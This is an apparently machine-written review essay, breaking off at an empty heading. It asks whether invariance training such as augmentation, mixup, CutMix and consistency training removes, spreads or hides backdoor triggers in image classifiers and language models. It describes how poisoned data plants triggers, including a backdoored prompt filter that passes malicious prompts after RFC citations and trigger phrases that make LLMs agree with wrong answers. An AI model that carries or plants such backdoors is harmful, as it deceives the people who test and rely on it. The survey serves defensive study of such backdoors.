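# Does training for invariance remove narrow learned triggers or spread them?

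## Learned triggers and training for invariance

A trained model can behave one way on almost all inputs and another way on the few that contain a particular feature. The second behaviour is called a *conditional behaviour*, and the feature is its *trigger*. Many conditional behaviours are harmless or useful, such as a chatbot replying in French to questions in French. An unwanted behaviour with a narrow trigger is a problem because a developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs may never include the trigger.

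*Invariance training* is any training that rewards a model for giving the same answer to altered versions of an input. Developers use it to teach models to ignore differences that should not matter, such as whether a photograph is mirrored or a question is paraphrased. They usually want to improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs or resistance to leading questions, not to remove hidden triggers. But the training also changes how strongly a model responds to small features of its input, and a narrow trigger is one such feature. The training might therefore remove an unwanted conditional behaviour, make it occur on more inputs, or leave it intact on inputs that nobody tests.

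### A square and a phrase

The simplest case comes from image classification. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They put a 3×3 black-and-white square on a quarter of the training images and relabeled those images "deer", whatever they showed. One network trained on this data classified 91.9% of unmodified test images correctly, and it classified every test image with the square as "deer".

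A stamped image is (1 − α)·x + α·t, where x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and α sets, pixel by pixel, how much of the original the pattern replaces. For a solid square, α is 1 on nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. When α was lowered to 0.2 on those pixels, the square was only a faint tint, but the attack still succeeded every time. The developer trains the network by minimising the ordinary classification error over clean and stamped images together. The square is the only thing all the stamped images share, and it predicts their label perfectly, so a network that relies on it makes fewer errors. A *poisoned example* is a training example that pairs the trigger with the unwanted answer. A *backdoor* is a conditional behaviour that someone plants on purpose, usually by training on poisoned examples.

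Language models learn backdoors in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the trained models correct the guess to Lima, but they agree with Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

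Poisoned documents can implant a trigger even when they are a tiny part of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger string, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In another experiment, they inserted a three-word Latin phrase into English passages and replaced the text that followed with its German translation. The model learned to switch to German after the phrase.

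Two measurements describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model handles correctly. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Li and colleagues exclude real deer from the ASR, because correctly labelling a deer would otherwise count as a successful attack. ASR is one kind of *firing rate*, the share of a stated set of inputs on which a conditional behaviour appears, and the choice of set matters a good deal.

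### Triggers that nobody planted

Narrow conditions also arise by accident. Developers assemble a chatbot's training data from many collections, each meant to teach one thing, and a collection often has a quirk of wording or format that accompanies the behaviour it teaches. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such cases in Tülu 3, a language model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training questions asked when someone invented a thing he had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer supplied rejected the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions of that form even when the premise was true. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

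Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. The model denied true inventions less often when they removed the examples about false inventions or added questions about true ones with correct answers, which is good evidence that the examples caused the fault. In other cases, the evidence is correlational. The word "elucidate" occurs roughly 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, with 85% of those uses in a single collection of programming exercises, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions unrelated to programming with code.

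Image models similarly learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls the resulting weaknesses "natural Trojans". An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

Most experiments on removing conditional behaviours use planted backdoors, and their results may not carry over to accidental triggers. Whoever plants a backdoor knows the exact trigger and can measure the attack success rate (ASR). For an accidental trigger, researchers have no list of triggered inputs to test, and the condition may be something loose, like a tone or a question format, that rewording doesn't change. When Murray and colleagues had each of their failing prompts reworded twenty times, the failure rate fell only slightly.

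### Kinds of invariance training

*Augmentation* is the oldest and most common kind of training for invariance. The developer adds altered copies of the training examples and usually keeps the answer the same. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods for images into simple transformations (flips, rotations, blurring), methods that generate new image content, and methods such as AugMix that chain simple transformations together at random. Cutout blanks out a random part of each image, and other methods blend two images and their labels. These do not directly encode an invariance, but developers use them for the same general purpose. The counterpart for text is paraphrase training, in which the model receives several wordings of a prompt, all with the same answer.

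Any method of training for invariance teaches a network to ignore some alterations but not others. Rance and colleagues showed this incidentally when they used rotation as a trigger. They rotated some CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees and relabelled them, and the trained network gave the planted label to every rotated test image, although its training also included random flips and shifts.

*Input randomisation* changes inputs at random, either during training or when the model is in use. A typical example is shrinking an image by a few pixels and padding it back to size at a random position.

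*Consistency training* differs from augmentation in where the answer comes from. Augmentation takes it from the dataset, whereas consistency training asks the model to agree with itself. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general form for the quantity that the training reduces:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling from the model, f is the model's output or an internal state, d is a distance measure, and E is an average over prompts and presentations. The formula does not include a correct answer to the prompt.

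In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, the developer records the model's answer to a plain prompt as the *clean target*. The developer then adds something misleading to the prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion, and trains the model to give the clean target anyway. A related method, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

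### Changes in training and changes at use

Altering images during training, for example by flipping them, changes the weights a model learns. Applying the same alteration just before a finished model classifies an image leaves the weights, and any backdoor in them, unchanged.

Li and colleagues tried the second arrangement on the deer classifier. Flipping each test image left to right cut the ASR from 100% to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The flip moves the square to the other side of the picture, where the network has not learned to respond to it. This works well, at least against a trigger that is not symmetrical, but the network keeps its learned response and still classifies a stamped image as "deer" if the image is not flipped. Souly and colleagues accordingly separate methods that modify inputs from methods that retrain the model in their survey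 of defences.

A low attack success rate (ASR) measured with a flip applied before the network describes the whole pipeline, and it does not predict what flips would do in training. A developer who does not know about the poison will augment the poisoned examples along with the rest and keep their wrong labels, which can teach the network to recognise more versions of the square. The literature uses "randomisation" for transforming inputs both at test time and during training, so results for one are easily mistaken for results for the other.

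### The trigger region and three outcomes

A backdoor rarely responds only to its exact trigger. The *trigger region* is the set of inputs that set off the backdoor behaviour, whether or not they contain the exact trigger. A *near miss* is an input that resembles a triggered one but lacks the exact trigger. It may fall inside or outside the trigger region.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, mapped part of one such region in a filter trained to label prompts as malicious or benign. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples in which a malicious prompt followed the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, and was labelled "benign". The trained filter then passed malicious prompts 96% of the time on average when they followed a citation of any RFC document, but only 17% of the time when they followed a citation in the same format that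 named another body or catalogue, such as ISO or OWASP. A filter built on a different base model and trained with the same phrase responded to the opening word "per" and largely ignored what came after it, so the poisoned examples alone do not determine which inputs will trigger the behaviour.

Invariance training could shrink the region to nothing (*removal*), enlarge it (*spreading*), or leave it only on inputs that nobody tested (*concealment*). The firing rates below are invented. They are for a model that has a trigger phrase and whose developer tests the exact phrase and ordinary prompts but no near misses.

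| State of the model | Exact trigger | Near misses | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before invariance training | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| Removal | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Spreading | 98% | 85% | 4% |
| Spreading, with the exact phrase suppressed afterwards | 1% | 85% | 4% |
| Concealment | 1% | 30% | 0% |

The residual 1% stands for ordinary mistakes, which even a clean model makes. Lelle's filter had an "attack success" of 1.7% when its training data contained no poison.

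A low ASR on the exact trigger rules out only the plain form of spreading, in which the original phrase still works. Removal, concealment, and spreading followed by suppression would all produce the same 1%. Suppression is plausible because a developer who discovers the phrase will probably train the model to ignore it, and this can succeed for the phrase itself while similar inputs still trigger the behaviour. Such a model also counts as concealed as long as nobody notices the 4% on ordinary inputs, so the outcomes can overlap. Testing one set of near misses would not settle the matter, because the remaining triggers may be inputs that nobody thought of as similar.

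*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that a very low ASR need not mean that the planted features are gone. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report image classifiers on which a repair had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance, while other patterns still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time. They found those patterns by deliberate search, and such a search can often fool a clean classifier too, so the 90% figure alone does not measure how much of the backdoor was left.

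In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions on unrelated subjects. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. The harmless recipes were not invariance training, so the experiment shows only that a model can pass standard questions and still give harmful answers in a particular context. After several years of work on planted triggers, Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that repair methods reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

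Published results can be used to support three views of invariance training, one for each outcome, but the views are reconstructions. Most of the researchers whose findings support one of them were studying a particular attack or repair, and few defend any of the three as a general law. Africa and Mani do make a general claim, which is that consistency training can either reduce or amplify misbehaviour. In their experiments it reduced some kinds and amplified sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

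## The case that altered inputs remove triggers

The argument for removal is based on a narrow trigger occupying only a small part of an input. The square in the deer classifier covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels and always sits in the same place. The features that show a photograph is of a horse, such as its legs, mane and outline, take up far more room. If a developer crops the photograph, covers part of it or blends it with another picture, enough of the horse usually remains to recognise, but the change may erase the square or carry it into a picture with a different label. In a training set full of such altered pictures, the horse predicts the label much more reliably than the square does, so training that minimises errors should favour the horse.

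Alterations can weaken the link between trigger and answer in two ways. If an alteration erases the square from a poisoned example but keeps the label "deer", the example becomes an ordinary mislabelled image. The network then has fewer examples of the trigger to learn from, but the square still predicts "deer" perfectly wherever it remains. This is probably a weak defence by itself, because a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The case for removal is better when alterations produce counterexamples, which are training images that contain the square but are labelled "horse" or "truck". The square then stops being a reliable sign of "deer".

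### How mixup, CutMix and Cutout change an example

Let x_i and x_j be two training images, and let y_i and y_j be their labels, written as lists of class weights with 1 for the given class and 0 for the rest. *Mixup* draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and trains the network on a blend of both images and both labels:

x̃ = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x_j
ỹ = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j

If λ is 0.7 and the images show a truck and a deer, the result looks like a double exposure, and the network should output 70% truck and 30% deer.

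Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, explain why mixup might make poisoned examples ineffective. A poisoned example often lies among images with other labels, so the network has to bend the boundary between classes around it, creating what the researchers call a "gerrymandered" region. Mixup fills the space between the poisoned example and its neighbours with blended images that have intermediate labels, so a sharp bend around a single point causes more errors than it prevents.

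A visible patch is harder to remove with mixup, which multiplies both the patch's strength and the weight of the attacker's label by the same fraction λ. The patch's strength therefore still accurately predicts the weight of that label. The deer classifier easily learned a square at a fifth of full strength.

*CutMix* replaces a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle of another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_i + (1 − M) ⊙ x_j

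M is a mask with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The rectangle has a random centre, and its sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image's area. The labels mix as in mixup.

CutMix can separate the patch from its label. Suppose an attacker has put a patch on pictures of trucks. If a rectangle from a deer picture covers the patch, the patch disappears and most of the "truck" label remains. If a small rectangle containing the patch is pasted onto a picture of a deer, the patch appears at full strength in an image labelled, say, 90% deer and 10% truck, which is a counterexample to the association between the patch and "truck". CutMix can also cut through a patch and leave half of it.

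*Cutout* blacks out the rectangle and keeps the label, so x̃ = M ⊙ x_i and ỹ = y_i. This erases the patch from some poisoned examples but never moves it into an image with another label. When the training data is poisoned, Cutout therefore mostly reduces how often the trigger appears, and it would probably weaken the trigger less than CutMix does.

### Augmentation while the network learns

Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. They added a 4×4 patch to either all or a tenth of the training images in one randomly chosen class, without changing the labels. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and checked whether it gave patched images from a different class the chosen class's label. The figures are averages over four runs.

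| Training | ASR, all images in the class patched | ASR, a tenth patched | Clean accuracy, all patched | Clean accuracy, a tenth patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 36% | 23% | 94% | 95% |
| Mixup | 100% | 42% | 85% | 95% |
| Neither | 100% | 57% | 85% | 94% |

CutMix did much better than mixup, as expected from the argument about patches and labels. Borgnia and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained with mixup can still associate the patch with the class, whereas CutMix may cut the patch apart.

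The nine-point rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because CutMix was repairing damage that the attack had done. When every truck in the training data has a patch, a network can learn the patch and ignore the truck, and it will then fail on ordinary trucks. Trucks are a tenth of the test set, so failing on them would account for about as much accuracy as the baseline lost. When only a tenth of the class was patched, there was little damage to repair, and accuracy rose by one point.

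CutMix did not remove the trigger either. An attack success rate of 23% or 36% is far too high to come from ordinary errors in a network that classifies about 95% of clean images correctly.

The methods ranked differently when Borgnia and colleagues tested them against Witches' Brew, an attack without a reusable trigger. The attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images, keeping their labels correct, so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. This is about as narrow as a conditional behaviour can be. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs against a network trained with ordinary flips and crops. Mixup reduced that to 45%, Cutout to 60% and CutMix to 75%, and each lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Blending four images at a time reduced the success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%.

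These figures are for an attacker who does not know about the augmentation. Borgnia and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepared the poison on networks trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. The attack's success rate then rose from 45% to 72% against mixup and from 5% to 55% against the four-image version. CutMix held up better, at 60%, perhaps because the attacker cannot know where the rectangle will fall. MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one the network handles worst, worked best. With Cutout copies, it limited the informed attacker's success rate to 20% but lowered accuracy by six points.

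The evidence from training on poisoned data shows only that augmentation can weaken a narrow link considerably, sometimes with no drawback. Mixup was the better mild defence against a single-image attack but useless against a patch on a whole class, so "strong augmentation" is too broad a name for whatever weakens the link.

### Augmentation as a repair

A developer who downloads a finished model cannot change how it was trained, but can continue training it on clean images. These images have no triggers or wrong labels, so augmentation cannot work by disrupting poisoned examples. Augmentation has to change the network enough to disturb the response to the trigger that the network has already learned.

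*DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searched 71 image transformations for ones that remove triggers, using three backdoored networks for the search and five others to check the result. It first applied each transformation to test images and discarded any that pushed accuracy below 70%, then ranked the rest by attack success rate (ASR). The best single transformation, a random shift, rotation and rescaling, only lowered the average ASR from 99% to 58%.

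Qiu and colleagues used the six best alterations for fine-tuning: the random shift, a version of shrinking and padding, a lens distortion and three median filters. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. The team applied all six to 10,000 clean images and trained each network on the altered images for five passes. When the network was in use, they also applied three of the six to every incoming image.

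With both stages, average ASR over the eight attacks fell from 95.4% to 5.3%, and average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%. Each stage was also tested alone on the three attacks used in the search. The table gives ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. The column for alteration at use alone is for all six transformations.

| Trigger | No defence | Altered at use only | Fine-tuning only | Both stages |
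|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 98.5% (90.0%) | 42.0% (61.0%) | 39.0% (78.5%) | 18.0% (81.0%) |
| Small pattern in a corner, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% (89.5%) | 13.5% (64.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) | 8.0% (82.5%) |
| Watermark, photographs of celebrities | 100% (96.0%) | 36.0% (40.0%) | 0% (90.0%) | 1.0% (91.0%) |

Only the fine-tuning stage counts as invariance training, and it worked well. It reduced the watermark to zero and taught the networks to handle distorted images, which is why accuracy held up much better than when Qiu and colleagues only altered images at inference.

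But fine-tuning alone did not work reliably. When the trigger was a coloured square on the same celebrity photographs, the ASR was still as high as 100% after fine-tuning alone, compared with 1.5% after both stages. The fine-tuned network still had its backdoor, and altering the inputs at use kept the square from setting it off, so the 5.3% average makes the training look better at removing backdoors than it was. The repair also needed a lot of clean data. The celebrity collection has only 11,070 training images, so a developer with 10,000 clean ones could nearly have trained a new network from scratch.

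A smaller comparison shows more clearly how much the result depends on the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposes repairing a backdoored network by training it to match the internal attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy of itself. Its appendix tests mixup and Cutout separately as repairs, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. These tests used CIFAR-10 for five attacks and photographs of German traffic signs for the reflection attack.

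| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | After mixup | After Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3×3 checkerboard | 100% | 68% | 28% |
| Trojan | 3×3 square computed from the network | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Blend | Random noise over the whole image | 100% | 99% | 15% |
| Clean-label | 3×3 grid plus slight noise, true labels | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| Sinusoidal | Faint stripes over the whole image | 100% | 52% | 100% |
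| Reflection | A reflection over the whole image | 95% | 9% | 92% |

Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger. This makes sense for Cutout, whose black squares look somewhat like a small square trigger but appear on correctly labeled images. The network may respond to a black square as it would to the trigger, misclassify the image and learn to respond less. Mixup does something similar for reflection triggers, because a photograph with a reflection in it is also a blend of two pictures.

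Two rows fit the resemblance rule less well. Cutout worked best against noise spread over the whole image, which looks nothing like Cutout's black square. Mixup had almost no effect on that trigger, even though the attacker had planted it by blending. The rule seems to explain some of the results reasonably well, but it could not have predicted all twelve.

The table compares each augmentation only with the unrepaired network, not with one fine-tuned on the same clean images without augmentation. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor by itself, so it may account for some of the improvement. The distillation method reduced the average ASR to 7%, compared with 70% for mixup and 60% for Cutout, which suggests that it is a better way to repair a network than either augmentation.

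This approach does not cover *semantic triggers*, which are meaningful parts of the scene, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes. Qiu and colleagues excluded them. Every alteration in their library is meant to keep meaningful content recognisable, so one that preserves the car will usually preserve its stripes too.

### Hiding the trigger from the labeller

Self-training can produce counterexamples more directly. A teacher network is trained on a small labelled set and then labels more images. A student network learns from the labels the teacher was most confident about, then becomes the next teacher. The teacher can also relabel the original images, which gives a developer a chance to discard the attacker's labels.

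In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated a fifth of CIFAR-10 as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. They poisoned a tenth of the labelled images with a 5×5 patch. When the student learned only from clean unlabelled images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.8%. This case is unrealistic because a developer who does not suspect poisoning would not know which images to leave out. When the teacher also relabelled the poisoned images, the attack success rate stayed at 99.98%, because the patch caused the teacher to assign the attacker's label again.

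Pal and colleagues therefore altered the labelled images before showing them to the teacher. They kept half of each image, enlarged it to full size and turned it upside down. The teacher was more likely to label the object correctly when the patch was cut off or out of place. The student then trained on the unaltered image, patch included, with the teacher's label, so a correctly labelled poisoned image served as a counterexample to the trigger.

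The results depended on how much poison the unlabelled images contained:

- With 1% of them poisoned, the ASR fell to 2.4% for a grey patch and 5.0% for a coloured one.
- With 10% poisoned, it fell only to 75% and 51%.

This is probably because Pal and colleagues altered only the labelled images. The teacher received the poisoned unlabelled images with their patches intact and gave them the labels the attacker wanted. Pal and colleagues had limited the alterations to protect accuracy, but it still dropped by 8 to 11 points across their experiments.

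They had chosen the crop and flip after trying many alterations on three kinds of backdoor. The reduction in attack success rate varied widely, and no single alteration worked against all three. A developer who has never seen the trigger cannot run that comparison.

### Random noise and a guarantee

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a new attack could overturn them. Randomised smoothing can give a mathematical guarantee instead. Its original form protects a trained classifier against small changes to a test image. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy copies look nearly the same with or without that change, so the vote cannot shift very far.

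*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to training data. The developer makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image in each copy, trains a separate network on each copy and takes a vote of their predictions. For each network, the developer also adds a fixed noise pattern to the test image, because a network trained on noisy images does badly on clean ones.

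The proof treats the problem as telling apart two training sets, one with the attacker's pattern and one without. After the developer adds noise, even the best possible statistical test will often fail to distinguish them. Training a network on the noisy data and looking at its answer is one such test, so it can do no better. This limits how much the pattern can change the share of networks that vote for each class. If the winning class leads by more than that limit, the pattern cannot have changed the result.

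For an attacker who adds one pattern δ to at most r training images, the vote is safe when

‖δ‖₂ < (σ / 2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the pattern, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, and σ is the strength of the noise. p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The largest allowed pattern grows with more noise and a clearer vote, and shrinks as more images are poisoned.

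The formula covers only very small patterns. Weber and colleagues tested one-pixel, four-pixel and whole-image patterns, all of size 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern of that size can change a single grey pixel by a tenth of its range. At the noise level they used for CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.2), and with a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula covers such a pattern in at most six training images. A 3×3 square that changes nine grey pixels by half their range has size 1.5. If someone stamped that square on a quarter of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as in the deer classifier, the formula would cover only patterns up to size 0.002 or so.

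Weber and colleagues fine-tuned networks on about fifty CIFAR-10 images, so only a few could be poisoned. They then tested the networks on images where the backdoor had worked against an ordinary network. The networks' vote was correct on 43% of these, and both correct and certified on about 24%. On larger photographs, the correct and certified share was 9% to 16%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by about three points, and each CIFAR-10 experiment required 1,000 networks.

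The guarantee is also narrower than "no backdoor". It compares the network with one trained on the same data without the trigger pattern but with any wrong labels still in place. Weber and colleagues note that an attacker who only changes labels could still do harm. They proved the argument for removal for one case, where the trigger is faint compared with the noise and appears in few examples. The visible patches in most backdoor experiments are far outside that case.

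### Triggers that survive when the picture does not

The argument for removal assumes that altering an input damages the trigger more than the real content. STRIP, a method for detecting triggered inputs, works because the trigger often survives alteration better than the real content does.

In the main example in *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to read handwritten digits. They stamped a small square on 600 of the training images and relabelled them "7". When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the network's answers varied with the digit they had added. When they blended a stamped 8 with the same digits, the network answered 7 every time, so the square still worked even though blending had made the 8 hard to read.

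STRIP turns this into a test by blending each incoming image with 100 random clean images and measuring the *entropy* of the network's answer to each blend, −Σ yₖ log₂ yₖ, where yₖ is the probability given to class k. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes. The developer averages the entropy over the 100 blends, and a very low average suggests a trigger.

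On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues compared 2,000 clean images with 2,000 that carried a small trigger. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.029, and the highest for a triggered image was below 10⁻⁸. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of digits with the square. It still worked when the trigger was 90% transparent.

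This is evidence against blending as a way to remove triggers, and it agrees with the patch experiment in which mixup left the ASR at 100%. STRIP blends images given to a finished network, while mixup blends both images and labels during training. But both results show that a strong trigger can determine the network's prediction even when blending weakens it.

Triggers may not be inherently fragile, because an attacker can choose a robust one. Gao and colleagues point out that a trigger meant for the physical world, such as a pair of glasses or a sticker on a road sign, has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. An attacker who makes such a trigger work has already trained the network to tolerate many of the changes a defender might try.

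Triggers do not always survive blending, however. *MISA* (2021) reports that blending often stopped some backdoored networks, trained on traffic signs and pictures of clothing, from recognising the trigger. In some cases where the trigger was in the main part of the image, triggered inputs had higher entropy than clean ones, and no threshold could separate the two groups. Gao and colleagues themselves found that STRIP can miss a backdoor that works only on certain classes. Such a backdoor depends on the image's content as well as the trigger, so blending can disrupt it by altering the content.

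Cutting and covering also differ from blending, so STRIP's results don't imply that a square trigger survives CutMix, which can replace it with a rectangle of another image. The view that altered inputs remove triggers therefore requires that the alteration destroy the particular trigger, or separate it from its label, often enough to matter, not that triggers be fragile in general.

### Work since 2025

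Most of the experiments above are from 2019 to 2023 and used small images and networks that are now old. More recent work tends to treat augmentation as one part of a defence. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) protects networks that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Its defence blurs the images with a Gaussian filter and uses complementary learning, in which a network learns which classes an image does not belong to. Together these reduced the ASR from 90% to 1% but also reduced accuracy on clean data.

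The defence then adds mixup to recover some of that accuracy. Mixing is meant to spread trigger patterns over images of all classes, so that the trigger is no longer associated with a single class. This seems to conflict with mixup's failure against Borgnia and colleagues' patch. A likely difference is that the mixed images here are unlabelled, so the attacker supplied no label for mixup to carry along with the trigger. In any case, the fall to 1% came from the filter and the complementary learning, before mixup was added.

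Reviewers have also become cautious. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that robust training often lowers clean accuracy or requires access to the training process, and describes a shift toward combining several defences. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a review of attacks that make a dataset useless for training, cites both the success of Borgnia and colleagues and a report that another kind of poison withstands CutMix, Cutout and mixup. It calls the effect of augmentation on poisoning unpredictable and recommends more study.

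When nobody planted the trigger, it is hard to know which alteration to use. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) examines networks that give right answers for irrelevant reasons, like the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. It notes that mixup, Cutout, CutMix and similar methods alter images without regard to what a given network gets wrong. It proposes using the network itself to guide the generation of images that specifically change the suspect feature, and training on those images. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a random black rectangle will usually leave plenty of grass in view. A picture of a cow on a beach is a counterexample, but to add one, a developer must first suspect the grass or have a method that finds it.

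## The case that altered inputs widen triggers

The argument for removal applies only when an alteration destroys the trigger or, like CutMix, carries it into an image with a different label. Developers most often use milder alterations, such as random crops that shift a photograph by a few pixels and flips that mirror it, which leave the label unchanged. If an attacker has put a square on a photograph of a horse and labelled it "deer", a small crop often produces a copy that is still labelled "deer" but has the square in a slightly different place. Training on many such copies could teach the network to respond to the square in all those places, although the attacker put it in only one.

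### What the training loss rewards

Suppose x′ is a poisoned image and y* is the attacker's label. T_θ is an alteration, and θ stands for its random choices, such as how far to shift the image. Training with augmentation minimises

L(w) = E_θ [ Σ ℓ(f_w(T_θ(x′)), y*) + Σ ℓ(f_w(T_θ(x)), y) ]

The first sum covers the poisoned images, and the second covers the clean images x with their correct labels y. Here f_w is the network with weights w, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer, and E_θ averages over the random choices. Li and colleagues wrote down nearly the same quantity to strengthen the attack on their deer classifier, but in their formula the attacker alters only the poisoned images.

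The label y* does not depend on θ, so the first sum is small only if the network gives the attacker's label to nearly all the altered copies. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the training label. If the network ranks another class higher, p is at most one half, so the penalty for that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average penalty over a set of altered copies is 0.035, the network therefore ranks another class higher on at most about 5% of them.

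Some altered copies lose the trigger, and these are harder for the network to fit. Without the square, a stamped picture of a horse is a mislabelled one, and the clean data contain thousands of similar pictures with the correct label. For images that look alike, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of the labels, so the correct label gets the highest probability as long as it is in the majority.

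A large network could instead memorise the mislabelled pictures one by one. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found some evidence against this. They measured the loss on poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was similar to that on clean images or lower when the trigger was present, but stayed high to the end when it was absent, so the network had attached the label to the trigger rather than memorising the rest of each picture. This support is indirect because their training set did not include the versions without a trigger, which a crop can add.

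### A patch under random crops

CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels. A standard augmentation adds a four-pixel border to every side, then crops a random 32×32 window from the enlarged image. The window can start at nine positions across and nine down, which makes 81 possible shifts.

Suppose a 3×3 patch is in the bottom right corner of the original image. Of the nine horizontal positions, five keep the patch's full width, two cut off one or two of its columns, and two remove it entirely. The same is true of the nine vertical positions.

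| What remains of the patch | Number of shifts | Share of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 × 5 = 25 | 30.9% |
| Part of it | 7 × 7 − 25 = 24 | 29.6% |
| None of it | 81 − 49 = 32 | 39.5% |

Twenty-five of the shifts keep the whole patch, leaving it zero to four pixels from the right edge and zero to four from the bottom. The network therefore trains on the patch in 25 places, only one of which the attacker chose. A random flip adds 25 more in the bottom left corner, where the patch is mirrored, for a total of 50.

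Among images without a patch, correct labels far outnumber the attacker's. If an attacker stamps a patch on a quarter of CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the ten classes, 1,250 of the 5,000 horses get the label "deer". In each pass through the data, the crop removes the patch from about 494 of these, while 3,750 clean horses keep the correct label. About 12% of the horses without a patch are then labeled "deer". If the attacker stamps 1% of the images, the figure is 0.4%.

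The 24 partial shifts are harder to assess. The loss also rewards the network for responding to fragments of the patch, but a single column of three pixels at the edge of a picture could easily occur in a clean photograph with a different label. Without such training, a network is unlikely to respond to fragments. *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoored face recognition, found that misplacing a trigger or covering part of it limited the attack.

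Widening also leaves fewer poisoned images for each trigger position. With 12,500 poisoned images, each of the 50 positions appears in about 77 images per pass, compared with about three when there are only 500 poisoned images. The argument from the loss depends on the network fitting its training data well, but a few poisoned images may not be enough for it to learn so many positions.

### Squares that stay put and squares that move

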